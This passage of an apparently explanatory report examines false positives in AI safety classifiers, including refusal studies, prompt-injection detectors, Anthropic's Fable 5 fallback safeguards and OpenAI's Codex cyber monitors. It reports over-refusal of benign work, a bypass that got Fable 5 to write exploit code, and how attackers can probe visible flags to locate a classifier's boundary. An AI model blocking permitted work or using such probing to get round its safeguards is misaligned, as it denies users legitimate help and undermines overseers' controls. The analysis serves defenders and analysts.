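Another test in the paper measured how well different kinds of information predicted refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The listed words, combined with users' claims to be authorised, scored 0.572. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt as numbers, scored 0.827. This also suggests that the models react more to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests than to single words. The result weakens the claim in Campbell's blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026),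 that vocabulary was the strongest signal in the data. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 have also complained of blocking that seems to follow keywords, but what looks like keyword matching can have a broader cause.

The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Rewriting the prompts to remove these mentions lowered the rate to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, but there were only about ten of these, judging by the published rates.

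All these refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching the responses for set phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer that called a file potentially malicious would count as a refusal. Such answers should be more common in malware analysis than in most other work, so the method may also exaggerate the differences between tasks. When three of the researchers read 200 responses themselves, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search counted 50%.

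### Keyword changes and specialist questions

A better way to isolate the effect of a word is to add it to a harmless prompt and see how the result changes. Chen (2026) tried this in *COGNIT-Guard* with Chinese questions about law and compliance. Inserting criminal-law terms into neutral questions raised false alarms by 84.2% in a model not trained for this field. Chen doesn't say how many questions he changed or whether the figure means percentage points. Changing the wording that marked a text as a question, while keeping the sensitive terms, did little to lower the model's risk estimate.

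The same model flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions (35.7%), and a second model flagged 90.3%. One example in the paper is the question of whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of law. After Chen trained the first model on questions from this field, it flagged one of the 238 (0.4%) and missed fewer violations.

The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a general Chinese safety test from 60.3% to 56.8% and raised its false-positive rate from 24.7% to 27.0%. Chen then mixed 458 general examples into the training data, which raised accuracy to 65.1% and cut the false-positive rate to 19.8%, while the model still flagged only one of the 238 legal questions. A company that retrains a scanner on its own false positives should include some general examples in the training data and test the result on both general and specialized text.

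Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested a filter on harmless questions from three specialist fields. The filter compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the first token of its answer with those the model produces for known harmful requests, so the results depend on which model the filter protects.

| Protected model | Security questions flagged | Medical questions flagged | Legal questions flagged |
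|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 8.8% | 13.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

With three of the models, the filter passed all 750 security questions, so attack-related vocabulary doesn't have to cause false positives. With Mistral, however, the filter flagged 82 of 500 general instructions, a higher rate than for any of the specialist sets. It flagged only one of those 82 when it protected Llama-3. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the way Mistral responds to a certain conversational pattern, which an analyst could not discover by reading the flagged text.

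### How far the test sets overstate the error rate

NotInject contains nothing but harmless prompts with trigger words, while normal traffic is a mixture. Let s be the share of harmless messages that resemble NotInject, f_t the false-positive rate on those messages, and f_o the rate on all other harmless messages. The overall false-positive rate is then:

f = s × f_t + (1 − s) × f_o

ProtectAIv2 wrongly flags 43.4% of NotInject's prompts (f_t). Its 2.8% false positive rate on PINT's harmless prompts can stand in for f_o, the rate on other harmless messages, although some PINT prompts may also contain trigger words. If 1% of harmless messages resemble NotInject's prompts, the overall false positive rate is 3.2%, and the NotInject rate is more than 13 times the rate on normal traffic. If 20% do, the overall rate is 10.9%.

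The mixture of harmless messages can change which detector produces fewer false flags. PIGuard flagged 12.7% of NotInject and 4.6% of PINT's harmless prompts, so its overall false-positive rate would be 4.7% in the first case and 6.2% in the second. By this estimate, ProtectAIv2, which catches fewer attacks than PIGuard, also produces fewer false flags until about 6% of harmless messages resemble NotInject.

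Tests built from difficult prompts sometimes overstate a scanner's false positive rate only slightly. Based on figures from Min and colleagues, Llama Guard 3-8B rejected 2.2% of prompts designed to provoke needless refusals and 1.4% of general instructions. Error rates above 10% can also occur without a test full of trigger words. Platform 3 in Unit 42's comparison blocked 13.1% of a set made up largely of everyday requests. Li and Liu think NotInject may even understate the problem in fields such as healthcare and finance, whose language it hardly covers.

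A company can estimate s by having someone read a random sample of its harmless messages, including those the scanner did not flag. It should also check who writes the messages with trigger words. If these messages make up 1% of the total and all come from the security team, ProtectAIv2 would flag about 3% of the company's harmless messages but 43% of that team's.

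## Claude Fable 5: a classifier set to block some harmless requests

When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's classifiers to block certain requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The developers of the detectors in the previous section, by contrast, wanted to remove their false positives. Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times and published figures on the results, but the figures measure different things.

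### Launch, suspension and return

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Classifiers check every Fable 5 request for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers as a fallback and the user sees a notice. OpenAI has a comparable system for its coding agent Codex. Anthropic argued at launch that a fallback is far better for the user than a refusal, and said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

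The share of requests that triggered a fallback may have been much lower than the share of sessions, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of a flag, a flag rate of 5% of sessions would mean about one flag per 390 requests. Real flags are unlikely to be independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will often ask another.

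The launch settings were especially strict in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a fallback. Fable 5 answered the question normally by the time the article appeared.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

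Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. It reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got that code elsewhere, so the additional false flags added little protection against this technique. Anthropic developed the classifier with the government while the controls were in force, which may explain why it accepted them.

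### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that this blocks. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and that the classifier scores 980 of these above 0.7. The other 20 look more like routine work and score between 0.3 and 0.7, as do 10,000 harmless questions about passwords, crashes and network settings. Lowering the blocking threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 would catch the last 20 harmful requests but also block the 10,000 harmless ones, or 500 for every additional harmful request caught. That ratio would be absurd for a filter against rude language, but a company might accept it if each missed request could lead to an attack on a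 hospital. Anthropic has not published its scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't calculate the real ratio.

The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic places the Amazon technique in this group. The margin would not stop a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

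Flags on harmless requests that the classifier was set to block are hard to categorize in an analyst's records. Users consider them false positives, but if an analyst reports one as an error, the provider may decline to fix it because the classifier is working as intended.

### Four categories of cyber use

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers should and should not block, divided into four categories. "Dual use" means that the same help could serve an attacker or a defender.

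| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, hiding from security software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
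| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

The categories help an analyst decide what to do about a flag. If Fable 5 refuses to help a penetration tester break into the website of a client who hired her, the flag is a benign trigger. She needs access that takes her job into account, and rewording the request would not help. A system administrator's request to list his company's public servers is in the low-risk category and may only have fallen within the margin. If a programmer triggers a fallback by asking why her program crashes, she should report it,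 since Anthropic says the classifiers are not meant to block debugging.

Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals carry out high-risk activities as part of their daily work. It says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Some prohibited activities, such as evading security software, also have regular defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

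The boundary between the two dual-use categories also changes over time. Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so the same request could become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. An analyst comparing a July flag with a November one therefore needs to know which version of the rules applied to each.

### Redrawing the biology boundary

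When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. It explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also believes that skilled attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

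On 7 August it announced a narrower biology classifier. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules on which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic changed it in five steps:

1. It rewrote the rules and described the harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments.
3. It produced new training data based on the rewritten rules.
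4. It retrained the classifier on this data.
5. It checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful requests and dual-use research.

Retraining can move the scores of harmless and harmful requests further apart, which raising the threshold can't do. Suppose the old classifier scored a question about a patient's liver test at 0.6 and a question about altering a toxin at 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.7 lets both through. New examples that label medical questions as harmless could teach the classifier to score the liver question at 0.1 and the toxin question at 0.8, so the original threshold of 0.5 would block only the toxin question. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, which fits this explanation, but it has published no scores and no count of harmful requests missed before and after retraining.

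In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users should see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, but Opus 5 now answers them instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says these remaining fallbacks make Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

In August, the 85% figure covered all biology fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a page from September, instead uses it for how much less often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In a hypothetical set of 100 fallbacks under the old classifier, 90 are on harmless questions and 10 are on research that Anthropic still wants to block. If total fallbacks fall by 85% and those 10 remain, 5 of the harmless questions still trigger a fallback, a drop of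 94%. If the 85% applies only to the harmless questions, 13 or 14 of them still do, and total fallbacks fall by about 77%.

### Fewer interventions in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5's previous ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted that the reduction addressed a major criticism from developers.

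Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic says that the new safeguards block "60% fewer false positives". This differs from the claim about interventions, which include correct flags as well as false ones. Part of the drop in interventions also comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not write exploits for them. If 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had been on requests to find vulnerabilities, allowing those requests would remove 30 interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the drop came from this change. The earlier level may also have been high, because the July classifier had increased flags on routine coding.

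Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, the figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

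| Date (2026) | Change | Anthropic's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions in which safeguards triggered |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% | Cases of one bypass technique blocked |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
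| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | Blocks in early testing in three Anthropic products |

None of these is a false-positive rate. The percentages also can't be multiplied together to get an overall improvement since June, because they cover different products and use different units.

### How an average can hide heavy blocking

Anthropic's launch figure could be consistent with heavy blocking of a few groups, like the security team in the previous section. If biologists and security staff accounted for 4% of sessions, and a fallback occurred in all of those sessions and in 1% of the rest, the overall rate would still be just under 5%.

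Independent testers found this kind of concentration in June, before the suspension. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked and once with each block counted as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
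|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely moved, but on GPQA Diamond Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. If the two scores differ only in how Vals AI counted blocks, the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the test, because the 37.6-point drop comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 then got right. Vals AI also reported that the classifiers blocked nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

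Other testers saw rates between these extremes. Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, the evaluators put the share at about 35%. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. This gap isn't a clean measure of what a fallback costs, because the tasks that set off the classifiers may have been harder to begin with. (The combined pass rate of 22.0% is also higher than a 35% share of fallbacks would imply, so the evaluators may have counted the two figures differently.)

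These results can't serve as false-positive rates either. An exam question about viruses is harmless, but in June Anthropic's policy was to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so most flags on such questions were consistent with the policy. The tests also contain far more advanced science than ordinary traffic does. The results are useful to a laboratory or a security firm, whose requests may be closer to the test questions than to the average session. But they predate the August update, so such a team would have to repeat the test on its own harmless requests.

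### The dispute over the margin

Complaints began within hours of the launch. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that researchers, developers and security specialists described many false positives, and that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Security staff have a particularly strong case because Anthropic concedes most of it. Anthropic chooses to block penetration testing and exploit writing, which defenders do every day, along with a large fraction of low-risk work. On its help page for Fable 5, it tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks. A defender whose request falls back gets a weaker model than the one she chose. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when it worked alone. The Amazon episode adds to the complaint because the new classifier made ordinary programming harder to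 block something that weaker models could already do.

Anthropic replies that Mythos 5 without safeguards can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that the same query can come from a defender or an attacker. Criminals can make money from such help, so Anthropic expects them to keep trying to get round the classifiers. It also argues that refining the biology classifier before release would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users who never ask about biology. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

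These tests show that the safeguards stopped a great deal, but they don't show that the margin had to be so wide. To settle that, Anthropic would have to publish how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones are blocked at each of several settings. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's with less than half as many blocks, a better classifier can replace much of the margin. Anthropic could still answer that it did not have this classifier in June.

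Security teams and life scientists can now apply for more permissive access through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The programmes give the provider information about the user that is missing from the text of a request. They do little for a hospital pharmacist or a web developer who triggers a fallback once a week and has no reason to join either.

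### Flags on text the user did not type

Rereading her last message may not show a user why she got a fallback notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and content from connectors, which link Claude to other services such as a company's mail or ticket system.

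Suppose a project manager asks Fable 5 to summarise the week's open tickets. One ticket, written by the security team, contains sample code for an attack on the company's login page. The code triggers a classifier, so Opus 4.8 writes the summary instead. The request is harmless, but the manager has no reason to suspect that the ticket triggered the classifier, and she may never have opened it.

The context can also cause repeated flags. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back, and then the same material may trigger the classifiers again. Anthropic advises editing the previous message and retrying, which often helps, but there is little reason to expect this to work if an attached file caused the flag. The manager could instead ask her question in a new conversation and add the sources one at a time until the fallback returns. This takes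 a few minutes with five tickets but is hardly practical for a coding agent that has read 300 files.

A colleague who repeats the request may not get the same result. IlSoftware.it reports that users suspected in June that the classifiers took account of their profiles and past conversations. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is factoring in "account trust signals" for its later Opus models, but it doesn't specify which signals. An analyst may need the same account as well as the same text to reproduce a flag from these models reliably.

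Where the flag appears also matters. In Anthropic's own apps, a label shows which model answered. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when testers ran Agents' Last Exam through Claude Code, the switches appeared in separate log events, not in the answers. The classifiers had labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", without specifying which. Developers who use Claude's API, the interface for other software, get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. Without one, a blocked request returns a stop reason and the status code 200, which normally means success, so a monitoring tool that counts only error codes would miss these blocks.

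### Visible flags and narrow targeting

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that Anthropic intended users not to notice. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the computing infrastructure for training them. According to the system card (Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards), quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, these requests would trigger no notice and no fallback. Fable 5 would answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal computation.

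The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI, and critics feared that it would prevent academics from testing the model properly. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or Anthropic had weakened it. Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June, one day after the launch. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. From then on, these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

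Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which according to Anthropic allowed a quick release with very few false positives. According to a copy of the statement on Hacker News, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time.

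The same reasoning applies to any classifier that shows users when it has flagged a request. Someone with bad intentions can submit many requests, see which are flagged and which are answered normally, and learn roughly where the boundary lies. The operator can respond by moving the boundary so that someone who gets slightly past it still finds nothing dangerous, but this creates more false positives for harmless users. If the safeguard is hidden, an attacker can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from a poor one, so the operator can keep the boundary close to the dangerous requests.

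More detailed explanations would make probing even easier. An attacker learns little from a notice that his request concerned cybersecurity, but highlighting the sentence responsible would save him many attempts. Honest users also need to know which sentence it was, more than they need any other detail.

But the claim that hiding a safeguard produces few false positives is hard to check, because people who don't know a safeguard has affected them can't report its mistakes. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report wrong flags and said the reports help it tune the classifiers. Disclosure can therefore reduce false positives over time, even if it increases them at first.

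Anthropic's help page suggests that a safeguard can be disclosed and still be precise. As of September 2026, the page lists biology, distillation and frontier language-model development as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard for frontier language-model development in June and had since made it visible. The page gives no rates, so "lowest" may only mean lower than in cybersecurity.

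Anthropic also charges for requests in these three categories that its classifiers refuse before any output appears, which makes probing more expensive. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests refused at the same stage. An honest user who triggers a false positive in biology has to pay too, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where such mistakes are rarest.

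A company that runs its own scanner can partly avoid the conflict by giving different explanations to the user who triggers a flag and the analyst who reviews it. It can show the user a short notice with a way to appeal, and show the analyst the category, the source of the text and the passage that raised the score. Fable 5's customers depend on Anthropic for those details, and their analysts often know little more about a flag than the user does.

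## OpenAI Codex: flags that users and organisations must interpret

When Claude Fable 5 falls back to another model, the cause is usually in the text it has just read. A flag in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also depend on the account's earlier activity. On OpenAI's API, a whole organisation can lose access over a few members' requests. An analyst can therefore read the latest request closely and find nothing wrong with it.

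### How the monitor worked at launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove obstacles to large-scale attacks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out, so it added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that these safeguards might affect legitimate developers, since a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" can help either defenders or attackers.

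According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), two models checked prompts, tool calls and responses. The first was a fast classifier that decided only whether the text concerned cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of such text. Anything it caught went to a second model, which reasoned about the text and decided whether it belonged to one of three categories:

- low-risk dual use, such as educational requests that could also help an attacker
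- high-risk dual use, such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning
- harmful actions, such as working malware or the theft of passwords from someone else's systems

OpenAI wanted the monitor to catch the last two. It used the results to send some requests to a less capable model, track each account's risk over time, and choose cases to investigate. An account that collected enough "strikes" could receive a warning, lose access to some capabilities or, in serious cases, be banned.

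OpenAI tested the second model on difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled. The examples included attacks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between low and high risk.

| Text checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flags on responses were wrong. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous exchanges. The figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, which presumably has fewer dangerous requests but also fewer borderline ones. Readers can't calculate the false-positive rate from them either, because OpenAI didn't publish what share of the test prompts belonged to the two categories the monitor was meant to catch. If the share was a tenth, the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of the other prompts. If it was a fifth, the monitor wrongly flagged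 about 33%.

The experts labelled text by category, so a flag on an authorised penetration tester's request for a complex exploit would count as correct. If such benign triggers are included, the share of flags that need no action could be even higher than these figures.

The monitor also missed dangerous text. Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for examples that it should have blocked, and OpenAI's experts confirmed 132 of them.

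### An unannounced change of model

The less capable model was GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the switch could affect an account and not just one request, and the account's owner could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic. At first, users saw a notice of the switch only in a test version of Codex's command-line program. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days.

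One subscriber discovered the switch without being notified. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that Codex had suddenly become much slower that afternoon and felt very different. He turned on detailed logging and found a response from 12 February with GPT-5.2 listed as the model. The log entry's status was "completed" and it contained no error, so a tool that checked only for errors would have missed the change. He linked to a report in Codex's public issue tracker, and later wrote that the rerouting had returned even though he had verified his identity.

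In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user accused the company of locking people out with false cybersecurity triggers. The user also repeated what appears to be an OpenAI message telling people to verify their identity and promising notices in every version of Codex.

It isn't clear how many of these flags came from oversensitive classifiers and how many from a software fault. OpenAI's launch documents warn that legitimate work may set off the monitor while the company calibrates it. Some users understood that a bug had wrongly flagged people, that OpenAI had since fixed it and that they didn't need to do anything. The cause matters to a flagged user because verification makes sense if her work resembles an attack but is unnecessary if a bug caused the flag. These complaints show how people experienced the rerouting, but not how common it was.

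### From rerouting to slower checks

By June 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and KenkoGeek (2026), a user of OpenAI's developer forum, was asking for GPT-5.3-Codex back. For some versions of the newer GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the silent switch with an additional automated check. Codex holds the response while the check runs, then either continues or withholds it. The user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable version, and OpenAI says this option won't switch models silently.

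Rerouting did not disappear everywhere. In August, OpenAI still listed a message about a fallback model among those that security customers might see.

In February OpenAI planned to check single requests instead of accounts in most cases. But in June, a high volume of recent requests that looked risky could still trigger additional checks on everything an account sent to two versions of GPT-5.6, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI also intended to apply these checks across Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow requests in the other. The checks are temporary, but new risky-looking activity can extend them, and OpenAI gives no fixed duration.

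### What a flagged user learns

The June notice begins "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." If the request doesn't pass, the user sees "This content can’t be shown". Some older versions instead show "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI says on its help page that a notice alone doesn't mean it has found a policy violation.

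These messages omit three things that an analyst would want first:

- **The span.** They don't identify the passage that caused the flag, or whether it was in the prompt, a file, a tool's output or the response.
- **The rule.** A user may learn that the subject was cybersecurity, but not whether the monitor saw high-risk dual use or a harmful action.
- **The score.** Nothing shows whether the case was clear or only just crossed the line.

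A provider has some reason to withhold these details, since they would also help an attacker probe the classifier. The messages about multiple flags also don't identify the earlier conversations that counted towards those flags.

A user can sometimes narrow down the cause by looking at which requests trigger the check. Suppose a developer asks Codex to repair a login test in a project that contains sample attack code. If only requests involving that code trigger the check, the code is the likely cause. If asking Codex to correct the spelling in an unrelated document also triggers it, the cause is more likely to be recent activity on her account, and rewording the latest request won't help.

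Warning emails can be just as hard to interpret. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, horiyuko157 reported using Codex only for ordinary web pages and a tool for editing them. The email did not identify the activity that triggered it, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the warning was wrong. A reply in OpenAI's forum suggested that the editing tool might have resembled misuse, but that only a manual review could confirm this and that details of the detection might not be available even then.

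OpenAI has since changed the wording in at least one product. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists "clearer safety-block explanations" and suggestions for safer follow-up prompts in a Codex release of 29 October. The announcement doesn't specify whether the explanations identify the text that triggered the block or the rule that was applied.

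### When an organisation loses access

Companies that build their own software on OpenAI's API face different rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says these rules apply to models that OpenAI classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity in a company's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the company's access to these models, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds.

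An organisation's total flags can pass a threshold even if no single person does anything unusual. Suppose a company has 400 developers who each send 200 requests a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one request in 2,000. The company would get 40 false flags a day, but each developer would average only one every ten days. If the organisation's limit were 30 a day, the company would lose access, and an investigation would find no one at fault. The limit is invented, and OpenAI may well adjust its thresholds for large customers.

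Suppose 25 of the 40 flags come from a nightly job that checks the company's software for known weaknesses. Without that job, the total would be 15. The company could fix the problem by moving or changing that one job, provided it can tell the job's requests from everyone else's.

OpenAI offers a field called `safety_identifier`, which an organisation's software can use to attach a different code to each end user's requests. If one user's activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access for that user alone, after warnings and a human review. Without these codes, it may cut off the entire organisation.

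A code for each user won't distinguish between two automated jobs that run under the same service account, so the company should record the workflow's name with every request, along with the API project, request ID, time and end user's code. It should also record how long each response took, because OpenAI says that API requests may take longer during an additional check.

Even with good records, an organisation may have to guess which requests OpenAI counted. For most organisations, the documented warning is the error they receive after losing access. Their analysts can start with workflows that handle security material, then look for any that were new or unusually busy in the days before the cutoff.

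For organisations with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep their content, OpenAI also checks requests one at a time and may return a `cyber_policy` error for a single suspicious request. An analyst can count these errors by user and workflow before the organisation reaches a threshold. The error can arrive partway through a response, so the application should save the partial text, which may contain the passage that caused it.

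The same code can therefore mean that OpenAI blocked one request, one user or everyone. A plainly harmless request from the affected user helps tell these apart. If it succeeds, OpenAI probably blocked only the earlier request. If it fails, the analyst can check whether other users' ordinary requests are failing too.

### Verified access for security work

When legitimate security work is flagged, OpenAI's main remedy is to identify who is doing it. The programme it launched in February as Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. OpenAI offers two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red also covers advanced, authorised security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

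The levels reduce refusals on different models, as OpenAI's rules stood at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |

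(The exception is Blue users whose organisation also has approval for Red.) A malware analyst with Blue access may therefore see more blocks after moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though her work and approval have not changed.

Approval for Daybreak takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular users or API projects, and in the Codex app the user also has to switch it on. An analyst investigating a flag on approved work should check these settings first, then the account, project and model. Even with Daybreak on, other safeguards still apply and the model may refuse. When the model refuses, it responds but declines to help, whereas a system-level safeguard can block, slow or reroute the request before the response is complete.

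Daybreak doesn't help with flags on a company's customers, because OpenAI restricts it to internal work. A firm that sells a security assistant can get access for its own testers but can't extend it to the product's users. The firm still needs a separate identifier for each customer, so that one customer's requests are less likely to make the others lose access.

Individuals have to meet further conditions, and OpenAI tells them to check their subscription plan, identity verification, account security settings and hardware security keys before contacting Support. They can also lose approved access through no fault of their own. In August, OpenAI said it had corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected accounts. Some people had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

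### Where to challenge a flag

The right route depends on what OpenAI has restricted:

| Problem | What the user or organisation can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
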